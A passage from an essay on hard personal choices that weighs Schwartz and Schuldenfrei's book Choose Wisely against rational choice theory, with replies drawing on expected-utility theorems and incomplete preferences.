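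Part of the choice also doesn't depend on what either life would feel like. If the woman believes that God has called her, or that her elderly parents need her nearby, she can weigh that now. She also doesn't have to make the whole choice at once. Convents usually give newcomers several years before they take final vows, but motherhood has no trial period. A woman of 24 could enter a convent and leave at 28 with time to start a family, whereas having a child first would delay the convent for decades. She can see the advantage of trying the convent first without knowing which life is better, although after four years there she may no longer want what she used to want.

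### *Choose Wisely*

In *Choose Wisely* (2025), Barry Schwartz, the psychologist behind the scale for maximisers, and the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei make a broader case against calculation. They criticise rational choice theory, which economists use as a standard for good decisions. Under this theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value.

They think this treats life like a casino. Calculation suits blackjack, where all that matters is how much you could win and how likely you are to win it, but in their view it suits very little else. They imagine someone wondering on a Saturday whether to go for a hike or help her daughter pack for a move, and ask what common scale could measure both. They call it "preposterous" to choose a job by scoring the salary, the colleagues and the interest of the work and adding up the scores. They concede that replacing judgement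 with calculation could be good in some areas of life, but think it leads to worse decisions in many others.

Their other complaint is that a demand for numbers makes people invent them. During the Vietnam War, the American government counted enemy dead to show the public that it was winning. According to Schwartz and Schuldenfrei, commanders then fought to raise the count instead of seeking a strategic advantage, and thousands of people died needlessly. Universities have similarly learned to improve whatever the magazine U.S. News & World Report measures in its rankings.

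In place of the theory, Schwartz and Schuldenfrei emphasise framing, which means deciding which aspects of a choice matter. Psychologists usually study framing as a source of mistakes. For example, a $500 suit looks cheap on a rack of $1,000 suits and expensive on a rack of $200 ones. Schwartz and Schuldenfrei think framing is also necessary, because people have to decide what a choice is about before they can make it well. They want people to do this in light of their own "constellation of virtues" and their lives as a whole. The woman in Samuel's example might ask which life would make better use of her patience, instead of how many points patience is worth.

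Publishers Weekly's review of *Choose Wisely* (2025) finds the case against the theory persuasive. But it says the book gives too little evidence that the theory is gaining influence in business, government and private life, and that this part can feel alarmist. The review also reports the charge that the theory encourages selfishness. That seems unfair, since Schwartz and Schuldenfrei themselves say the theory leaves people's values up to them. For example, someone who cares only about her daughter can follow the theory by maximising her daughter's happiness.

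The Vietnam example is also weaker than it looks, because a defender of calculation would reject the body count too, as a bad proxy for winning the war. Even in a casino, judgement has to come before calculation, since a man who has promised his wife to stop gambling shouldn't be working out the odds at all.

Economists can answer the complaint about inventing numbers with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some set of numbers. The numbers only summarise what she already prefers, so she doesn't have to score her colleagues or her salary first, but she also can't use them to form a preference between the convent and motherhood. One of the conditions is that she can rank any two options, which Samuel's example calls into question.

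The economist Robert Aumann dropped that condition in 1962 and showed that much of the theory still holds. Later economists represented incomplete preferences with several sets of numbers and counted one option as better only if it scored higher on every set, as in the table of weights. A person choosing between six jobs could use a spreadsheet this way to discard any job that another beats on every weighting she takes seriously. If two jobs are left, she can stop adjusting the weights and spend a day at each office.
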